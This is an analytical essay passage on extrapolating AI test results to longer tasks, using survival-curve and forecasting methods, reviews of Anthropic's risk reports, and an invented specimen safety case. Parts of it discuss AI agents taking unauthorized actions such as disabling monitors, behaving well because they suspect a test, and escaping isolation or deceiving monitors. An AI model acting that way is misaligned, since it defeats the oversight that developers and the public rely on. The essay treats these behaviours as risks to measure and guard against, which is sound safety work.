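Evidence about the distant point itself can separate curves that fit the data equally well. Suppose another evaluator gives the AI model 20 independent 16-hour tasks of the same kind, and it completes one. Multiplying each curve's earlier weight by the probability it gave to that result, and rescaling, gives new weights:

| Curve | Weight from short tasks | Probability of 1 success in 20 | New weight |
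|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.4% | 7% | 0.2% |
| Weibull | 37.6% | 30% | 57% |
| Log-logistic | 62.0% | 14% | 42% |

The average falls only slightly, from 12.7% to 11.5%, but the Weibull now ranks first, because just twenty results at the right length reversed the ranking based on all the shorter tasks.

When no such results exist, experts' estimates can be used instead. *Structured expert elicitation to inform long-term survival extrapolations using alternative parametric distributions* (Ayers, Cope and colleagues, 2022) covers a cell therapy for multiple myeloma with a median follow-up of 13.3 months. Six experts used a version of SHELF to agree on a distribution for survival at three, five and ten years. The researchers then fitted seven curves, first to the trial data alone and then to the trial data combined with the experts' distributions. They scored the fits with the deviance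 information criterion (DIC), a Bayesian measure similar to AIC.

On the trial data alone, the Gompertz curve had the best score, and the other six curves were within about five points of it. When the experts' estimates were added, the gap between best and worst grew to 14 points, and the Gompertz dropped to next to last because it had predicted very low survival after the trial. If these scores were put into the exponential formula, with DIC in place of BIC, the Gompertz's weight would fall from 39% to 0.1%. Adding the experts' estimates also narrowed the range of predicted five-year survival from 0–25% to 5–17%.

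Vague expert opinions are much less help in choosing between the curves. Cooney and White used a linear pool to combine several experts' views on a leukemia therapy, giving a range of 28% to 70% for four-year survival. Adding this pooled opinion changed the best-fitting curve from the exponential to the log-logistic, but all eight curves remained within three DIC points of each other.

Experts can also be wrong, and then the weights favor the wrong curve. In Cooney and White's simulations, an expert's estimate generally improved the extrapolation if it was within 25% of true survival, in relative terms. When the analyst had fitted the wrong type of curve, even an estimate 40% too low helped.

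Outside information tends to bring the curves closer together. McConnell, White and colleagues (2025) found this with a kidney cancer trial in *OP20 Incorporating External Information In Survival Extrapolation Using A Simplified Bayesian Approach*. But this agreement isn't independent confirmation, because the same outside estimate influenced every curve.

The weights can also change over time. *Blended Survival Curves* uses one curve for the trial period and moves gradually to another based on outside evidence. In its leukemia example, experts estimated that about 1.3% of patients would live beyond 15 years. The researchers turned this estimate into 300 imaginary patients, at most four of whom lived that long, and fitted the long-term curve to them. Choosing 300 was a judgment about how much to trust the estimate, so they also tried numbers from 10 to 500.

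Another option is to replace the separate curves with one flexible curve fitted to all the evidence. Yao and colleagues consider this ideal when practical. The *survextrap* software works this way, and its long-term estimates have low uncertainty only if the long-term data are strong.

### Averaging trends in AI progress

When trends predict very different dates, the average of those dates can be a poor forecast under every trend. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, the accelerating trend reaches a horizon of 125 years in December 2029, and the exponential trend reaches it in July 2032. The midpoint is about April 2031. The exponential trend gives less than a 2.5% chance of reaching that horizon so early, while the accelerating trend would probably have reached it more than a year before.

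The trend that levels off almost never reaches a horizon of 125 years, so it usually has no date to average. A forecaster can instead average each trend's probability of reaching that horizon by a given date. With equal weights on the four trends, the average would not rise much above 75%, however far ahead the forecast went.

Weights based on fit would have failed badly in February 2026. Ge and colleagues had a sigmoid with a mean squared error of 27 for 15 AI models, against 340 for METR's exponential. If we treat the errors as normally distributed, the BIC difference is

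15 ln(340/27) − ln 15 ≈ 35,

after the penalty for the sigmoid's extra parameter. That would have favored the sigmoid by more than 40 million to one. The formula takes both errors at face value, although they weren't directly comparable. Within two weeks, METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 was far above the sigmoid's likely ceiling.

Equal weights wouldn't have made the forecast accurate either. METR's original seven-month trend implied about three hours for that date, and an average can't be higher than its highest prediction. Cotra's January forecast for the end of 2026 did better because she used her judgment to allow for a faster pace than the longer trend showed.

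### One average or several scenarios

The case for averaging rests partly on its long record in other fields. In *Forecast combinations*, Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) review more than 50 years of research and conclude that combined forecasts are substantially more accurate on average than the individual forecasts in them. Equal weights are hard to improve on, partly because estimating better weights introduces its own errors. In an early forecasting competition with 1,001 data series, the simple average was more accurate than the individual methods.

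There is also a mathematical reason. For equal weights,

(error of the average)² = average squared error of the curves − variance of their predictions,

so the average can never do worse than a randomly chosen curve does on average. How much better it does depends on where the truth lies. If true success at 16 hours is 9%, the average of our three curves is off by less than one percentage point, while the typical (root mean square) error of a single curve is six. If the truth is 30%, all three curves are too low. The average is then off by 22 points and the typical curve by 23, so averaging gains almost nothing.

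Wang and colleagues likewise expect little benefit from combining forecasts that use the same data and similar methods. If two forecasts have equally large errors with correlation r, averaging them multiplies the error variance by (1 + r)/2. Averaging therefore halves the variance if the errors are independent, but reduces it by only 5% if their correlation is 0.9. For curves fitted to the same AI test results, the correlation is probably closer to 0.9 than to zero.

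The main objection to averaging in safety decisions is that the average can hide the dangerous possibility. Suppose a developer considers a release acceptable only if the AI model would succeed at fewer than 10% of certain harmful 16-hour tasks. The equally weighted average of 8% meets the limit, but the log-logistic prediction of 15% doesn't. A reader who sees only the 8% can't tell that the highest and lowest predictions differ by a factor of nearly 40. With the BIC weights above, there would be a 62% chance that the limit was exceeded.

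Averaging too early in a calculation adds another error. Suppose the developer wants the chance of at least one success in ten independent tasks. That chance is 4% under the exponential, 61% under the Weibull and 80% under the log-logistic, for an average of 48%. If the developer instead averages the per-task success rates first, the result is 8% per task, which gives a 57% chance over ten tasks. The 48% figure is correct if a single curve applies to all ten tasks, so the developer should complete the calculation under each curve before averaging.

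Presenting scenarios separately keeps the disagreement visible, but Jackson and colleagues object that readers then weight the results informally, by their own opinion of what is plausible. A company could also emphasize whichever scenario suits it. Averaging requires the analyst to state the weights, so others can dispute them.

A buyer deciding which office tasks to automate can reasonably use the average, because overestimates on some tasks may offset underestimates on others. A developer who has to stay below a safety limit should check that limit against every curve the evidence hasn't ruled out, and report the average only alongside those results. Pooling whole distributions gives some protection. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) proves that a linear pool of well-calibrated forecasts is too spread out, and *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear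 Pool* (2024) shows that the excess grows as the forecasts disagree more. That extra width covers the gaps between the candidates, but it may not reach a true value that lies beyond all of them, as Claude Opus 4.6's horizon did.

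## Writing and maintaining the case for a claim beyond the data

After fitting curves, consulting experts and perhaps averaging, a developer may still have several plausible predictions for tasks longer than any it has tested. Someone then has to decide whether to use the agent on them, and a safety case sets out the argument for that decision. If the claim stays inside the tested range, the test results can support most of the argument. If it goes further, the writer also has to defend the step from the results to the claim, which takes six more things:

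1. the tested range, including the number of runs, the tools and the conditions
2. the assumption that carries the claim past that range
3. evidence for the assumption, other than a good fit inside the range
4. rival assumptions that fit the same results about as well, and what each predicts
5. a margin between the prediction and the highest risk the decision-makers would accept
6. the observation that would make the developer withdraw the claim.

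Without the sixth, a developer can explain away almost any later result.

### Assumptions behind a clean evaluation

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, listed the assumptions behind evaluations of dangerous abilities. Evaluators usually think of ways an AI model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for them, and test whether the model can do those tasks. If it can't, they infer that it is safe in that respect. The inference holds only if the evaluators have thought of every important route to harm, a model that fails a proxy task would also fail the harmful task it represents, and they have got the best possible performance out of the model.

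Predicting the next model requires further assumptions. Evaluators look for precursors, abilities they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. The precursors must appear early enough for a scheduled test to fall between them and the dangerous abilities. Evaluators must also track everything that makes models more capable and use it to make accurate forecasts.

Barnett and Thiergart thought developers might be able to justify some of this for misuse by people, since evaluators can try to outdo the attackers. They saw no way to justify it for AI models acting on their own, which might find ways to cause harm that no person had considered. They proposed that regulators require developers to publish and justify their assumptions, have outside experts review them, and stop development if the justification is inadequate.

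*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can show what an AI model is able to do but can't establish an upper limit on its abilities. In one cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a common type of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% with one attempt and 100% with several, both more than the 50% that a tenfold safety margin on the first result would have allowed for.

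Barnett and Thiergart are right about tests alone, but other evidence can help. After a release, many users try to get the most out of a model, and what they fail to get it to do is also evidence. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart also objected that forecasts of AI abilities had no track record. Some now do. Deployment Simulation's forecasts were often close for ordinary chat, while those from METR's original seven-month trend were too low every time.

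### Buffers and retesting

Some developers have tried to build a margin into their testing schedules. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic aimed to design its tests so that if a model passed, a model with six times the effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) should still be below the danger threshold.

If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, a buffer of size B lasts ln B/ln g years. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses ninefold growth as an example of a normal year, and at that pace a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months. If progress becomes twice as fast, effective compute grows 81-fold in a year and the buffer lasts less than five months. Testing every six months would then be too infrequent, though it would be enough at the normal pace.

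Anthropic dropped the buffer in October 2024. It had found that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish a buffer, and Anthropic (2026) explains that its techniques could not give confident predictions of that kind. The company also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six because the shorter interval had led to rushed testing.

Other developers had the same problem. Barnett and Thiergart found in 2024 that Google DeepMind's first framework also discussed a buffer explicitly, and that OpenAI's depended on one implicitly. Such frameworks have since influenced legislation, including California's SB-53 and the EU AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

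Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 8, 2026, has these provisions:

| Subject | Provision |
|---|---|
| Regular reports | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication |
| New public model | A separate analysis if it is significantly more capable than every model whose risks Anthropic has already analyzed publicly |
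| New internal model | A separate analysis within 30 days of finding that it could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research |
| Similar models | Anthropic may analyze them together "with appropriate justification" |
| Forecasts | An *expected* doubling in the pace of AI progress can count towards the threshold for automated AI research, as an observed one can |
| Margin | No numerical buffer |
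| Earlier decisions | Anthropic must report notable changes in its safeguards and review internal releases made between reports |
| Outside review | Compulsory if a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public report leaves out important information |

Anthropic itself decides whether a new model is "significantly more capable". It may have to decide before the full analysis is done, so treating a new model as similar to an old one is an extrapolation.

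Stating in advance when a case will cover later models makes it easier to check whether the case still applies. In a pilot report on sabotage, Anthropic (2025) set out such conditions for its case for Claude Opus 4. Opus 4.1 met them, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. Both were already on sale when METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* in October 2025. Readers could tell from the conditions that the case was out of date for Anthropic's newest models.

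The failure of a case also needs to have consequences. Anthropic's early policies committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Under version 3.4 of the policy, it commits to delay in narrower circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its leading competitors have strong safeguards, though it remains free to pause at other times.

### One published argument, step by step

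In February 2026, Anthropic published its first Risk Report under the new policy. In one section, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research and development in any domain. The argument extended beyond the test results in several steps.

Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the tests meant to rule out the ability to automate AI research, so its scores gave only a lower bound on its capabilities. A patient who is alive when a trial ends likewise provides only a minimum survival time.

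*From a staff survey to the AI model's limits.* METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the conclusion about the model's limits depended mainly on the opinions of 16 employees. Even if all 16 had said that the model could not replace a researcher, up to 17% of all staff might have disagreed, assuming a random sample. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because its questions were too coarse and people find such judgments difficult. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

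METR objected to inferring "very low risk" from "cannot automate research", arguing that AI could speed up research substantially, and so add to the risk, well before it could do all of the work.

*From AI research to every domain.* According to its current policy, Anthropic tests models on AI research because they are probably strongest there. This is plausible, but training can change which domains a model is strongest in.

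Extending the claim from Opus 4.6 to less capable models is the safest step, as long as the weaker model isn't better than Opus 4.6 at some particular kind of research.

METR concluded that the evidence in the report did not establish the claim, and that it would probably have disagreed with the claim on that evidence alone. But in May it agreed with the conclusion because of its own later tests and because nobody had publicly reported Opus 4.6 automating a key domain. Three months of public use had provided some of the evidence that the tests could not. Anthropic could not have used that evidence to decide whether to release the model, because the evidence only became available after the release.

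Another part of the February report failed for a different reason. Anthropic later discovered that contractors had held 133 million conversations with its models while the filters against biological weapons were off. It had not considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic revised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low" and said similar unknown problems were now more likely. Fitting a curve to test results could not have revealed this error, because the error was an omission from the list of ways harm could occur. Anthropic deserves credit for reopening the claim publicly, but the labels don't show how much the estimated risk rose.

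### A claim just below its threshold

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also thought a factor above two was plausible. METR used figures from that version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one leading indicator.

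Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research centers on a doubling in the pace of progress, and 1.97 is only 1.5% below that. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's own estimate of the acceleration, made a few months later, ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. With that much uncertainty, nobody could reliably tell 1.97 from 2.

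METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. An early warning is useful because it comes before the danger, so a developer should act when the estimate nears the threshold. "About two, and possibly more" would have been a better description than "not yet by a factor of 2".

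Anthropic had also revised the threshold on July 8, a week before that date, to clarify that a constant overall pace would not meet it, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Anthropic gave reasons for the change, but a safety case should record the definition in force when the developer makes the claim, so that later revisions don't change what would refute the claim.

### Arguing from earlier AI models

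Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August also argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behavior everywhere. Its four arguments are based on experience with earlier Anthropic models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of the actual training, and tests of the models' behavior. Two of them support only the weaker conclusion that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

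Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose the chance of misalignment is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, before considering four arguments against it, and each argument makes the odds three times smaller. If the arguments are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 324, or a chance of about 0.3%. If they overlap so much that they are worth only two independent arguments, the odds fall to 1 to 36, or about 3%.

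If models behave well because they suspect they are being tested, both the current model's test results and the record of earlier models could be misleading. Anthropic acknowledges that models may suspect tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale. Either would weaken the argument from earlier models, so the case should include an estimate of the risk that doesn't rely on that argument.

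### Drugs that NICE funds provisionally

The Cancer Drugs Fund pays for some drugs provisionally, under an arrangement called managed access. During this period, the health service uses the Systemic Anti-Cancer Therapy (SACT) database to record how long patients in England stay on the drug and how long they live. NICE later reopens its decision on the drug.

Claire, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the use of real-world evidence from managed access*, describe what happened when NICE's Decision Support Unit put these records into the economic models for drugs that had left the fund. Survival was typically lower than in the trials, and patients often spent less time on treatment. Across the 11 appraisals reviewed, using the records had these effects on the cost per QALY:

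| Effect of using the treatment records | Appraisals |
|---|---|
| Cost per QALY at least 20% higher (199% higher in one) | 5 |
| Cost per QALY changed by less than 5% | 4 |
| Cost per QALY lower (by 22% in one) | 2 |
| Results likely to have influenced the committee | 5 |

Shorter survival doesn't always make a drug worse value. If a drug costs £40,000 more per patient and adds two QALYs, the cost per QALY is £20,000. If patients in practice gain only 1.5 QALYs but stop treatment earlier, so that the extra cost is £30,000, the cost per QALY is still £20,000. If the extra cost stays at £40,000, the cost per QALY rises to about £26,700.

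The Unit chose cases where the records seemed to differ from the trials, so these results don't show how often that happens. The records also covered only patients on the new drug. To estimate survival on the older treatment, the analysts assumed that the drug's relative effect was the same as in the trial, which the records can't test. For example, if the hazard on the new drug was 70% of the hazard on the older treatment in the trial, and patients in practice had a hazard of 0.42 a year on the new drug, the analysts would infer a hazard of 0.60 a year on the older treatment.

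These findings are compatible with those of Beale and colleagues, who found that clinicians' survival estimates were usually too low. Beale and colleagues compared the estimates with later results from trials, while the SACT analysis compared trial patients with ordinary patients. A company could extrapolate a trial curve perfectly and still overestimate survival in practice.

The health service routinely collected these data, but companies and committees rarely used them to update the economic model because they had no guidance on when or how to do so. Claire and colleagues recommend that companies include such an analysis at every re-evaluation where feasible and justify any omission. The most useful lesson for AI may be that a developer that promises to "monitor" a release should write down beforehand which results it will collect and how each would change the decision.

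### What could carry over to AI

Like managed access for NICE, a provisional release could give a developer data from real use, a fixed date for a new decision, and a real possibility of saying no. AI developers can collect the data much faster because they can run hundreds of long tasks at the same time, while a cancer trial may need years to observe survival.

Independent data would be harder to arrange for AI, because a developer usually controls its own logs, whereas the health service controls the SACT records. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could veto the review's publication, though it made no redactions. Access has since improved. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*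 that Anthropic has embedded METR and two other evaluators in the company with "employee-like access" to its models.

AI models also change faster than reviewers can assess them. METR published its review of the July 15 models on November 5, almost four months later. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon of the leading models would have doubled in that period. A case should therefore cover a specific model with specific tools, and state which measurable conditions a successor must meet before it can rely on the same argument. A new name or a small change in average test scores isn't enough to determine whether the argument applies to the successor.

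The comparison with NICE is weakest when harm can't be reversed. NICE can stop paying for a drug that turns out to be poor value, although it can't recover the money or the health that other spending would have provided. A developer can't recall malicious code after others have copied it, and it can't ethically wait for a catastrophe to get data. During a provisional release, the developer should therefore count *attempts* at serious misconduct, in a setting where safeguards stop them from having any effect.

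The provisional period has to include internal use, because a powerful model could do harm inside the company before its public release. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed a new model's release by six weeks and limited its use by employees. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could be longer if progress on safety was unsatisfactory by January. The company will also experiment with waiting two weeks before it uses frontier models to train later ones.

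### A specimen case for 80-hour tasks

Published cases are long. The August report runs to 186 pages, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Although previously skeptical of such reports, thezvi found that this one disclosed a lot of new information, some of it alarming. A one-page summary can't replace that detail, but it can show readers which assumption the conclusion depends on.

The specimen below concerns a software agent tested on tasks that take people up to 16 hours. Its developer wants to use it on 80-hour tasks. All the figures are invented. The formula for the rival assumptions is

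upper bound at 80 hours = 1 − exp(−0.0025 × 5^k),

where 0.0025 is the upper bound at 16 hours, 5 is the ratio of the two lengths, and k describes how the hazard changes. It is constant at k = 1 and rises with task length when k is higher.

| Part of the case | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent attempts a serious unauthorized action in fewer than 2% of 80-hour software tasks. Serious actions include deleting data, entering outside systems and disabling the monitor. |
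| Tested range | 1,500 runs on 16-hour tasks and 500 each on 4-hour and 8-hour tasks, all in copies of the company's own software. Reviewers confirmed no serious attempts. The monitor catches 80% of attempts that staff plant in transcripts, so the 95% upper bound at 16 hours is 3/(0.8 × 1,500) = 0.25%. |
| Bridging assumption | Serious attempts follow the formula, with k no higher than 1.3. |
| Evidence for it | Minor breaches, such as editing a file outside the task, occurred in 1% of 4-hour runs, 2% of 8-hour runs and 4% of 16-hour runs. This suggests k is about 1, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 1.6. Serious attempts may follow a different pattern. |
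| Rival assumptions | Falling hazard (k = 0.6): 0.7%. Constant hazard: 1.2%. Rising hazard (k = 2): 6%. A new kind of failure that begins after 16 hours: no upper bound. |
| Margin | 0.8 percentage points if the hazard is constant. None at k = 1.6, which gives 3.2%. |
| Decision | Do not release the agent for general use on 80-hour tasks. Run a pilot of 200 such tasks, drawn at random from real work, in an isolated environment. A person must approve any action that affects outside systems or that nobody could undo. |
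| Withdraw the claim if | Reviewers confirm one serious attempt, minor breaches occur in more than 28% of pilot runs, or the monitor catches fewer than 80% of attempts planted in 80-hour transcripts. |
| Models covered | This version, with its current tools and instructions. A successor starts again with the 16-hour tests. |
| Review | After 200 runs or three months, whichever comes first. An outside reviewer has the full logs and can add a rival assumption or a dissent to this page. |

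The existing tests can't justify general use, because they don't rule out values of k above 1.3. The pilot measures 80-hour tasks directly, so it doesn't rely on k. If it finds no serious attempts, the upper bound on their rate will be 3/(0.8 × 200), or 1.9%, just under the limit. One confirmed attempt would raise the bound to about 3%, so the developer would withdraw the claim after a single case. If the true rate were 6%, the monitor would catch about ten attempts in 200 runs, so the pilot would be very unlikely to miss a problem that large.

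Using real tasks also reduces the risk that the agent behaves well only because it suspects a test. But a successful pilot would support only the 2% limit. Over 10,000 tasks, that limit would still allow up to 200 attempts, so the approvals and isolation would have to stay. A claim about 400-hour tasks would need a new case.

### Whether the numbers give false precision

A critic could fairly object that "1.2%" looks like a measurement, although it depends on an invented formula and an assumption about k. A manager might repeat the number without the assumption. The developer could also choose rivals that make its preferred answer look moderate.

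Replacing the numbers with "very low" wouldn't remove these problems, because that phrase also depends on assumptions, and readers can't tell what result would contradict it. In the specimen, the estimates range from 0.7% to 6%, with no bound for a new kind of failure, which shows how little the 16-hour tests can settle. The numbers also determine how large the pilot must be and when to stop it. The developer should round them and always present them with rival estimates. Letting an outside reviewer add a rival estimate makes it harder for the developer to choose only convenient ones.

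Barnett and Thiergart's objection is more serious, because it concerns whether the pilot is safe. If an agent could escape the isolated environment or deceive the monitor, counting its attempts would neither prevent harm nor give a reliable rate. A configuration mistake led to Anthropic's four incidents, so the developer shouldn't take isolation for granted. Before each run, it should check from inside the environment that outside systems are unreachable. If the developer can't show that the isolation would hold against this agent, it shouldn't run the pilot.
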